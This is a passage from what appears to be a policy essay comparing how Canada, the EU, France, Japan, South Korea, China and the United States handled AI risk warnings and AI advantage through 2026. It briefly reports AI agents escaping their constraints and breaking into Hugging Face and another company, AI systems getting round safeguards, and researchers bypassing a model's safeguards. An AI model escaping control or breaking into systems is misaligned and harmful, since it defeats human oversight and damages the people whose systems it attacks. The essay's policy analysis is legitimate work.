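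Displacement better describes what happened to the tests for loss of control, because officials left them off the list rather than converting them to another use. Testing for weapons and cyber attacks continued, and more companies took part. A government could want these remaining tests for ordinary national security reasons, even if it had never heard a warning about human extinction.

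## Canada, the European Union and other governments

Advocates warned about AI risk most directly in Britain and the United States, so neither country shows what a government would have done without hearing the warnings. If the warnings made states want AI advantage, the governments whose leaders heard them most should have turned towards it most sharply. Canada and the European Union heard them early and often. Japan and South Korea heard them mainly through international talks, while the French government weighed them against the objections of a promising French company. China had already set out in 2017 to lead the world in AI.

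### Canada

Two of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did much of their work in Canada. The country also had an early policy of promoting AI growth. Its first AI strategy, in 2017, mainly aimed to recruit leading researchers, according to Global News' *In his first year as AI minister, what has Evan Solomon accomplished?* The Logic (2025) reported that Ottawa had committed billions of dollars over the previous decade to attract researchers and encourage data centres.

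Justin Trudeau's government opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024. In that year's federal budget, it had promised C$50 million over five years for the institute and C$2 billion for computing power. It therefore committed forty times as much to economic ambition as to the institute, even while ministers were talking a good deal about risk. The government had also introduced a privacy and AI bill covering high-impact systems, but Parliament had not passed it when the 2025 election began.

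Evan Solomon became Canada's first AI minister after that election. In his first speech, in June 2025, he said the government would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and that Canada's task was "not to scare people" (Shankar 2025, *Canada's new AI minister says he won't 'over-index' on AI regulation*). He argued that international constraints on AI had not worked because the United States and China did not want any, and that it would be a "waste of time" for Canada to regulate alone. He also wanted the government to support Cohere, a Canadian developer of large models, to "champion our champions" (Global News, *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*).

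These are the reasons the displacement explanation predicts. Canadian technology executives had been complaining that the federal government dwelt on risks and bought too little AI. Solomon, who treated the warnings as a distraction from growth, gave the executives much of what they wanted.

Canada's government published a new strategy, "AI for All", in June 2026. In *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, ministers wrote that nations leading in AI would increasingly shape markets, technical standards and the balance of power. They promised to support "globally competitive Canadian champions", build computing centres under Canadian control, and raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. The government was partly pursuing advantage and partly trying to depend less on other countries.

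Ministers also noted that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, and that Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI. The government wants everyone to use AI, and ministers argued that people will not adopt what they think is dangerous. They offered safety as the remedy and set aside C$50 million for the safety institute to track new risks, do technical research and evaluate models openly. That is less than 2% of the C$2.7 billion the government initially invested in the strategy.

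Solomon's tone changed again that September. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had hacked another company, and a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic had accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed a "technology stability board", modelled on the body that monitors the global financial system. Solomon said it would evaluate models before release, and that concerns about frontier models "slipping out of control" were real but not new (Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). But when an interviewer asked whether AI posed an existential risk, he said only that the government took all risks seriously.

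Carney also joined the leaders of 19 other countries in a statement at the United Nations. They described AI systems getting round safeguards and breaking into real computer systems, and asked member states to consider an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026)). By December Solomon was calling such a body urgent, though he would not say whether it would definitely be created (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)). He spoke days after an apparent attack on federal computers, and gave the safety institute another C$2 million for cyber defence research.

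Canada put more money into safety research than into its institute. It agreed to invest C$150 million in LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, which is trying to design a new kind of AI that is safe from the start. Germany agreed to invest €100 million. According to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026), the German digital minister said that his country's wider alliance with Canada was "very much" about avoiding dependence on the United States and China. The investment could therefore reduce catastrophic risk and also give both countries a technology of their own.

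The budget of November 2026 included up to C$1.6 billion for a stake in Cohere, more than ten times the money for LawZero, and plans for 500 megawatts of computing capacity for Canadian companies, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). The government planned the computing capacity because large technology firms had bought up much of what was available, leaving smaller Canadian ones short. The renewed warnings coincided with new proposals for shared oversight, while ministers continued to justify the industrial spending on economic grounds. The Government of Canada says the country has one of the few companies in the world that build frontier models, so an international board could restrain a Canadian firm as well as foreign ones.

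### The European Union

The European Commission published an AI strategy in 2018, partly to keep up with American and Chinese investment, and proposed its AI Act in 2021. At first the Act mainly covered particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Rules for general-purpose models came later, and safety advocates pushed for them. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in her State of the Union speech of September 2023.

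The final law, which came into force in August 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. British and American testing, by contrast, is voluntary.

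In 2025 the Commission shifted its emphasis towards growth. It withdrew a proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act. In Paris that February, von der Leyen announced an investment programme that included "gigafactories", computing centres large enough to train frontier models. Europe had been trying to catch up since 2018, but this ambition was narrower and more expensive. The commercial success of large models can explain the shift, as it can the similar one in Washington.

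In 2026 EU lawmakers passed a package of amendments, the Omnibus, that delayed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, where the harms are familiar. But in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, which are the rules closest to the warnings of 2023. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, can now demand information from developers, and the Commission can fine them.

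These rules may have survived partly because they were harder to change. Trump could end Biden's reporting rules on his own, but the Commission needed the agreement of governments and the European Parliament to change the Act. In September 2026 von der Leyen said Europe wanted to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluation, verification and early warning. She also planned to invite the leading companies to discuss how to support their efforts to slow development. By then she had heard the warnings for three years and was pursuing both regulation and investment.

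### France

France was one of the first countries to change course. In 2022 it proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for self-regulation instead, so that European companies could compete in "the global race of AI".

The warnings came between France's two positions, so the timing alone is consistent with their having prompted the change. But Mistral was also founded in that period, and it raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been Macron's minister for digital affairs, and he warned that the cost of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral". Kraus finds the French reversal easier to understand given this background, and adds that Macron had supported start-ups since 2017. Protecting a new national company was reason enough for the government to oppose the rules, without any warning about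 extinction.

The warnings may also have hurt the advocates' cause in France. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that the push for the AI Act had used up political goodwill and left a French government that seemed to treat interfering with safety efforts as a priority. Advocates had wanted only the rules for general-purpose models, but to save them they had to defend the entire Act, including parts that industry disliked. This was a backlash against regulation rather than a case of warnings stimulating interest in AI, since the French could resent the rules without finding AI's dangers impressive or even credible. Leicht's account is plausible, but he offers little evidence to separate the advocates' effect from Mistral's.

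Roland Lescure, the finance minister, expressed a similar suspicion in September 2026. He said the leading companies were calling for a slowdown because they wanted everyone behind them to slow down "so they can stay in first place". A warning from a rival's chief executive may therefore strengthen a government's wish to compete even if its ministers do not believe the warning.

Yet two months later Macron led the largest new effort outside Washington and Beijing to control frontier AI. On 9 November he gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, including Bengio, and announced the Paris Call (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)). Governments and developers promised a common framework for evaluating models, especially for risks from cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control. They also promised to put non-sensitive results in a public repository, and developers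 promised to build ways to shut down their models (ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026)). Macron's 2025 summit statement had mentioned none of these dangers.

The new promises are voluntary. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, and that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the text lacked teeth. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories also said they wanted "the necessary foundations for safe adoption", so Macron had not given up his economic aims. The AI companies Mistral and Cohere signed too, which suggests that neither company expected the terms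 to do it much harm.

In January 2025, the French government created INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security. It coordinates existing public agencies, including the cybersecurity agency, and has no regulatory power.

### Japan and South Korea

Both countries had national AI strategies before 2020, aimed largely at industrial strength. Japan then chaired the G7 group of large democracies in 2023 and launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The code covers tests for biological threats and for models that copy themselves, so Japanese officials had considered the main catastrophic risks by the end of that year. Much of that material came from Washington. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, said the code was "built heavily upon" promises companies had made to the White House.

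Japan opened an AI safety institute in February 2024. That November, six months after co-chairing the Seoul summit, South Korea opened one to research and test AI risks. In 2025 Japan passed a law to promote AI research and use. Some commentators considered South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, far friendlier to innovation than Europe's, although it also requires developers of the largest systems to assess and reduce risks.

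Neither Japan nor South Korea had a general AI law to retreat from, and South Korea added new duties, so Kraus goes too far in counting both laws as part of a retreat from safety. In both countries, safety work grew alongside support for industry. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the Paris meeting of November 2026 and cited the expertise of her country's institute, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). She also said that states might take different approaches to monitoring models. Japan was not among the six governments that Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) listed as signing.

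### China

The order of events in China is the reverse of what it would have to be if warnings had led the government to pursue AI advantage. The government announced a plan for world leadership in AI in 2017 and signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Most of China's frontier safety bodies and commitments came after that. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made safety commitments through an industry alliance. In February 2025, China introduced a counterpart to the foreign safety institutes at a closed meeting during the Paris summit. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes it as a network of existing organisations whose work includes testing models and reducing risks such as fraud.

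China's early start shows that a state can pursue AI advantage energetically without an influential safety movement. But warnings could have affected the Chinese effort indirectly, through American policy. The Cairo Review essay, by a critic of export controls who attended the Paris meeting, describes one such route. People worried about AI safety popularised the idea of controlling AI by restricting access to computing hardware. They first worried about misuse by anyone, but in 2021 and 2022 the concern narrowed to China. Officials, some of them from the think tank CSET, then helped shape the chip controls of October 2022. In response, China tried harder to build its own chip industry.

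The essay also traces the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in AI so great that nobody can catch up, to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for writing about the dangers of AI. According to the essay, American officials took this idea from the safety literature and treated it as a reason to develop the most powerful AI before China does. If so, warnings helped intensify the race well before 2023.

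The evidence is mostly about who published what and who later worked where, which makes the influence credible but doesn't show how large it was. American officials gave military reasons for the controls, and would have had those reasons anyway. China's own planners had listed high-end chips as a weakness in 2017, so they already had reason to build more before the American controls. The controls probably made that work more urgent, and fear of advanced AI may have been one of several motives for imposing them.

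Chinese commitments deserve the same caution as Western ones. Xi Jinping agreed with Carney in November 2026 that stronger cooperation on AI governance was important, but the official Canadian account, as relayed in Pollak's *Carney calls lack of global AI rules an 'enormous risk'*, mentions no new regulator or treaty.

### Comparing the six

| Government | Contact with the warnings | Earlier ambition in AI | Changes in 2025 and 2026 | Safety body now |
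|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | High: Bengio and Hinton at home; Bengio joined an official advisory council in 2026 | Research strategy of 2017; billions for talent and computing | Minister rejected a focus on warnings, then called for a global safety board; growing support for Cohere | Safety institute tracks risks, evaluates models and studies cyber defence |
| European Union | High: advocates worked on the AI Act; von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement | AI strategy of 2018 | Liability directive withdrawn, high-risk duties delayed, computing centres planned; enforcement for general-purpose models began | AI Office supervises general-purpose models under binding rules |
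| France | Moderate: disputes over the AI Act, then the summits | National strategy of 2018; support for start-ups | Summit for investors in 2025; Paris Call in 2026 | INESIA coordinates evaluation by public agencies |
| Japan | Moderate: led the G7 talks of 2023 | National strategies before 2020 | Law promoting AI; took part in the Paris Call meeting | Safety institute works on evaluation |
| South Korea | Moderate: co-chaired the Seoul summit | National strategy of 2019 | Law combining support for industry with some safety duties | Safety institute researches and tests risks |
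| China | Lower from foreign advocates; signed the Bletchley Declaration | Plan of 2017 to lead the world by 2030 | Launched a safety network; did not sign the Paris Call | Network tests models and works on risks such as fraud |

These cases give little support to a strong version of the claim that warnings about AI risk led governments to pursue AI advantage. China had the clearest early ambition and probably the least contact with foreign advocates. France turned towards industry when it had an AI company to defend. The European Commission heard many warnings and kept its rules for the most powerful models. Canada fits the claim best because it had high exposure to the warnings and made a large push for national champions, but its ministers explained that push by citing productivity, trade and dependence on foreign suppliers.

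The ratings of contact are rough judgements based on public events. A single private conversation may have mattered more than a summit, and a prime minister at a meeting about extinction may be more interested in data centres. Because the comparison covers only six governments, changing the rating for one or two would also change the pattern.

These governments also did not decide independently. France helps to make EU law, and Canada, France and Japan belong to the G7, in which the EU also takes part. G7 statements on AI were mostly hopeful in 2017 and 2018 and discussed risk at far greater length in 2023. In June 2025, when Canada hosted, the leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that did not contain the word "safety". Some apparent changes of mind by several countries are therefore one group of leaders agreeing on a text. Copying could also hide a stimulus effect, if the warnings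 started a race elsewhere and one of these governments then joined it.

Famous AI scientists tend to live in countries with strong universities and AI companies, so advocates had the most access to governments that already had something to gain from the technology. Even if the governments most exposed to the warnings had pursued AI advantage hardest, their countries' AI industries might have been the reason. Caution may also bias the comparison the other way, because a cautious government is more likely to invite advocates in and to regulate afterwards.

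Following the same government over time avoids some of these problems. In June 2025 Solomon thought Canada was hearing too many warnings. After the warnings grew much louder in September 2026, he and Carney asked for international testing, and Macron moved in the same direction. Canada and France had both become more willing to support restraint, though neither dropped its plans for industry. But the louder warnings coincided with break-ins by AI agents, and ministers may have responded mainly to the break-ins.

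## The United States since April 2026: dangerous models and renewed government control

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company did not release it to the public. By the end of June, American officials who had spent more than a year removing limits on AI companies had caused Anthropic to switch off two newer models and had asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own. These officials were reacting to what particular models could already do, whereas the warnings of 2023 had mostly concerned models that did not yet exist.

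### A model that finds security holes

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner didn't intend, such as read a hospital's patient records. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities. The model could also work out how to exploit them, which greatly shortens the time a hacker needs to prepare an attack. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair the mistakes. Anthropic therefore gave the model first to a limited group of companies and organisations that would look for vulnerabilities. Much of American policy over the following months concerned who should get this early access and who should decide.

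The White House soon began to reconsider its hands-off approach. On 4 May journalists reported that it might act on cybersecurity and require companies to get government approval before releasing new models. The next day CAISI, the American testing office, announced agreements with three more developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from trying to beat China by innovating quickly without guardrails.

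Pre-clearance would have gone further than anything Biden did, since he had required companies to report on their models but not to ask permission to release them. Trump's officials chose a much weaker measure. An early draft of their order asked developers to give the government access to models up to 90 days before release, and industry representatives objected that this would delay their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). Trump postponed the signing, and the final order cut the period to 30 days.

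### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. In it, he credits American leadership in AI partly to his refusal to burden companies with rules. But he concedes that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" and gives several agencies 60 days to deal with them.

The agencies had to create secret tests of how well models can carry out or prevent cyber attacks, and set the level of ability above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement in which a developer would ask whether its model qualified and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government would then choose "trusted partners"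 to use the model early and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end with the release to those partners, not with the public release that some news reports mentioned. A company could offer a much shorter period, or none. Trump specified that this part of the order did not authorise mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permits for new models.

Other sections were more conventional. They gave officials 30 days to improve the defences of federal computers and set up a clearinghouse that would find vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Trump wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get better tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

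The order covers only cyber attacks. Biden's order also covered biological weapons and models that evade human control, and it used computing power as a rough stand-in for ability. Trump's officials would measure ability directly, which should produce fewer false alarms about large but harmless models. But a model that could help a terrorist make a virus would not fall under the order unless it was also good at hacking.

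The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the order as continuing an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security. It pointed out that the voluntary design would leave gaps if important developers refused to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if officials had too little time to find the risks. Trump provided no new money. The government would also collect sensitive details about models and vulnerabilities in one place, which could attract the attackers it was trying to stop.

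Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, on the government's own use of AI rather than on protecting others from it. He told defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", and asked that the systems they adopted be reliable and controllable. Biden's 2024 memorandum had similar aims, so the government already wanted access to frontier models before Mythos, though Mythos may have made this more urgent.

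### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic also released Fable 5 that month, a model for the public with extra safeguards, and the more powerful Mythos 5. Sy and Hudgins report in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then told White House officials that researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everybody.

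Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. Many cybersecurity experts who saw the researchers' report thought the government had overreacted, because other models could do some of the same things. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter saying officials had "taken the best models away from defenders" and put American leadership in AI at risk.

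Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, issued the order in a letter. He used export controls, the kind of law his department had applied to advanced chips in 2022. He feared that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. But the ban covered foreigners everywhere, including civilians from allied countries such as Canada.

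In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown found the department's legal argument novel in several ways. The department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it had none. The firm accepted that concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis but said a worldwide ban on those grounds had no precedent. A company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

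On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic said they were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, so it may have been more willing to act against Anthropic than against another company. But hostility to Anthropic cannot fully explain the action, because officials soon made a milder request of OpenAI.

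### GPT-5.6 and an unpublished framework

OpenAI showed the government its next model, GPT-5.6, before release. On 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos, the company announced that, at the government's request, it would first give the model only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider release while it helped officials develop a repeatable process. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* called the new reviews "nominally voluntary" and the policy "AI interventionism". The administration later approved the model.

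OpenAI had good reason to agree because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks before. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that enforces export controls, made the threat fairly plain to Congress in July. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in Trump's order, according to S&P Global (2026). Trump had ruled out mandatory pre-clearance in June, but a company that avoided the voluntary reviews now risked losing its foreign customers.

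Officials finished the testing framework by Trump's deadline of 1 August. When they invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to a briefing, they had not yet shown the companies its details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was final but did not publish it, say what the tests measured, or give a starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

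In October the government had still not published a definition of a covered frontier model or criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a water company refused early access to a model could not tell whether it had failed a test or lacked connections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA would both set the standard and decide which models met it, with nobody outside the agency to catch its mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, should check the tests, and that NIST should publish what a trusted partner must be able to do.

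Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of how officials measure hacking ability might help a developer prepare its model for the test or show attackers which models to steal. These risks do not explain why the criteria for trusted partners need to be secret.

### How CAISI lost influence

CAISI had been testing frontier models for the government since the Biden administration, when it was called US AISI. Yet Trump's order had the NSA decide which models were dangerous, and mentioned CAISI's parent agency only among those to consult. A week after he signed it, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the report and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials.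 In May, the Commerce Department had already removed a web page about CAISI's new agreements without explaining why.

The directive came amid growing concern that people could misuse Mythos and similar models for cyber attacks or biological weapons, and that danger might justify publishing less. But the *Journal*'s report also suggested a contest inside the administration. It called the order a win for Cairncross and for Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and its unnamed sources said some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies contributed to the president's programme.

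CAISI also seems to have had little say in the bans and approvals. Transformer reported that the decision on Mythos and Fable resulted from a struggle among people close to Trump, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick signed the letters but appears to have had less influence. CAISI's director was briefed on the models, and his staff seem to have tested one of them days before Anthropic took it offline, but the results apparently made little difference. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic restore access.

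Kessler gave Congress a different account. He said the ban "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and named CAISI as the office that made such assessments. He also confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed the letter. Both accounts could be partly true, since officials might have used CAISI's findings to support a decision they made for other reasons. Publishing the assessment would have helped settle this, but CAISI was no longer free to publish.

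CAISI lost influence and a public voice, but its staff continued to test models, and officials reportedly expected them to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary reviews. No law required anyone in government to listen to CAISI, and its budget was small. A House bill would increase its funding to $20 million and require a study of moving it out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers considered moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments, because Commerce's job of promoting business could conflict with testing for danger.

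Senator Ted Budd, who valued CAISI's reports on Chinese models, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish again. He argued in the letter that open research also strengthened American AI (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Even a supporter of public testing therefore defended it in terms of AI advantage.

### Rogue agents and a voluntary accord

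Mythos alarmed officials because of what people might do with it. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their constraints and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. The incident was an example of loss of control, a risk that Lutnick had left off CAISI's list of tasks in 2025 and Trump had omitted from his order.

More incidents followed. Concerns about AI were already growing in Washington as voters worried about losing their jobs pressed lawmakers to curb it. The break-ins added to those concerns, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), and researchers warned of danger more loudly. By early October, several Democrats and Republicans in Congress were calling for more action.

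Trump's main response was the White House accord of late September, in which technology companies promised to police themselves through internal controls and outside reviews. The promises were voluntary, though he called them "morally binding". The accord's full name, the White House Accord on Superintelligence Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities, includes Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI, which he told the executive branch to use in official papers.

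He refused to put "brakes" on development, arguing that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage and that federal law enforcement could deal with people who misused the technology. The argument about law enforcement applies better to a criminal who uses a chatbot to rob a bank than to an agent that breaks into a company without being asked. The accord did not require any company to delay a model, and some of the executives who signed it had more to gain from voluntary promises than from a law.

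### An intelligence chief takes charge

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton was a Wall Street lawyer who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, and had no background in the technology industry. The other members included the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's technology office, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Vice President Vance and Bessent also joined.

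The group had 120 days, until early February 2027, to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do. Under its charter, it was to address threats while preventing regulation that could stifle innovation. Trump said its purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" and to protect Americans' interests.

Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that the "risk of not being first is high" because falling behind would increase AI's dangers, particularly from adversaries, and being first would make them easier to address. Few American officials have stated the argument behind the stimulus reading so clearly. Clayton had also rejected a pause, arguing that other countries would carry on, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

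But Clayton also wanted some oversight, and compared his plan with the government's early support for aviation and air safety. On 17 October he said Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His group was considering requiring companies to report incidents. He cited Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He said developers were responsible for what their products did.

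A reporting law would make companies disclose some dangers after they appeared, but would not let officials stop a model before release. It would still restore a little of the mandatory reporting that Trump had ended.

In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI. The founding memorandum, described in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), says the task force should safeguard American leadership and prevent misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies. Its lawyers would also advise on how to promote innovation without "burdensome regulation".

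### Talking to China while restricting its chips

In September Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. If a Chinese AI agent began attacking American banks, for example, Beijing could tell Washington that it had not ordered the attack. This might prevent retaliation if Washington believed it. Days later Trump said he did not want to govern AI jointly with Xi.

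Bessent, who led the American side of the talks, said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should have "no illusions" about their differences. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that a week later nobody had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

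On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China could no longer count on renting abroad the computing power it was unable to buy. The State Department and Bessent's Treasury Department had helped draft the limits, so the Treasury was working on cooperation with China and restrictions against it at the same time.

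In Shenzhen, Xi called for joint work to guard against AI's dangers and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese state outlet Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said in an interview afterwards that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

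These promises are vague, and both countries are still pursuing an advantage. But the talks suggest that officials alarmed by AI have options besides racing. The United States could warn China about a runaway agent without helping Chinese companies build agents, just as rival nuclear powers have kept hotlines while building missiles.

### What each measure does

The same measure can reduce danger and help the United States stay ahead, and officials often wanted both. The table separates what each measure does, or would do if it worked, from what its supporters said about it.

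| Measure | Reduces danger | Keeps capability from rivals | Secures state access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence and clearinghouse, June | Yes, by finding and repairing vulnerabilities | Indirectly, by making theft harder | In part: agencies may get covered models as defensive tools |
| Voluntary reviews under the order | Yes, if defenders use the head start | Only for a short time | Yes, for up to 30 days |
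| NSPM-11, June | A little, by asking for controllable systems | In part, through better security at data centres | Yes, as its main aim |
| Controls on Mythos and Fable, June | Possibly, though similar models remained available | Yes, as its stated aim | Not directly |
| Limited first release of GPT-5.6, June | Yes, if the first users repaired their systems | For a few weeks | Yes, with a say over who used it |
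| White House accord, September | Possibly, if companies keep their promises | No | No |
| Warning channel and talks with China | Possibly, by preventing misunderstandings | No | No |
| Limits on remote access to chips, November | Possibly, by slowing dangerous work in China | Yes, as its main effect | No |

The pause on CAISI's reports is hard to classify because it kept findings from rivals, but also from hospitals, researchers and voters who might have used them. The Super Intelligence Force had made no recommendations by November, so its effects are harder to judge than its aims.

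### Control, advantage or restraint?

These events support the fear that alarmed governments will seek control. Officials gave the decision about dangerous models to an intelligence agency, kept the standard secret, worked with the companies to choose early users and put an intelligence chief in charge. They restricted particular models through a letter or a request to one company rather than through public rules. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's openness to outside interests and its contradictory impulses about regulation undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI.

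The government also showed some restraint. For 18 days it accepted the loss of two of America's best models, despite the objection that this endangered American leadership. A government that cared only about leading would probably have fixed the problem quietly with Anthropic. But the restraint was partly accidental, because Anthropic's technical limits turned Lutnick's attempt to exclude foreigners into a ban for Americans too. The staged release of GPT-5.6 is better evidence of restraint, since officials meant to delay an American product for customers at home as well as abroad.

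Officials limited who could use finished models, and when, but none of these measures stopped a company from training a more powerful one. Advocates who worry mainly about hackers and terrorists may find such limits useful, but the limits don't restrict training, which is the dangerous step for those who fear that a future model will escape control.

Trump had ordered the government to pursue leadership in AI in 2019 and again in January 2025, so the alarm of 2026 probably did not give him that aim. It did change how his officials pursued the aim, and it gave Clayton a new argument for it. The episode does not directly test whether the warnings of 2023 led governments to pursue an advantage in AI, because officials were responding to a model's demonstrated abilities, a complaint from a chief executive and a series of break-ins. Any of these could have alarmed them even without warnings from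 AI safety advocates.

Britain and Canada had much of the same news that autumn, and their leaders called for international rules and independent checks. They had less to lose, since most of the companies such rules would restrict are American. Frightened governments seem to choose first the policy they already favoured, and the US government already favoured staying ahead in AI.

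## Other explanations for the change of direction

Governments also had reasons to turn towards growth and advantage in 2025 that did not depend on warnings about catastrophe. American voters had elected a president whose party disliked Biden's AI policy, a Chinese company had released an impressive model, European economies were growing slowly, and AI companies were lobbying for lighter rules. Each can explain part of the change, but none affected every government that changed direction, and some came too late to have caused the decisions that people attribute to them.

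### The American election

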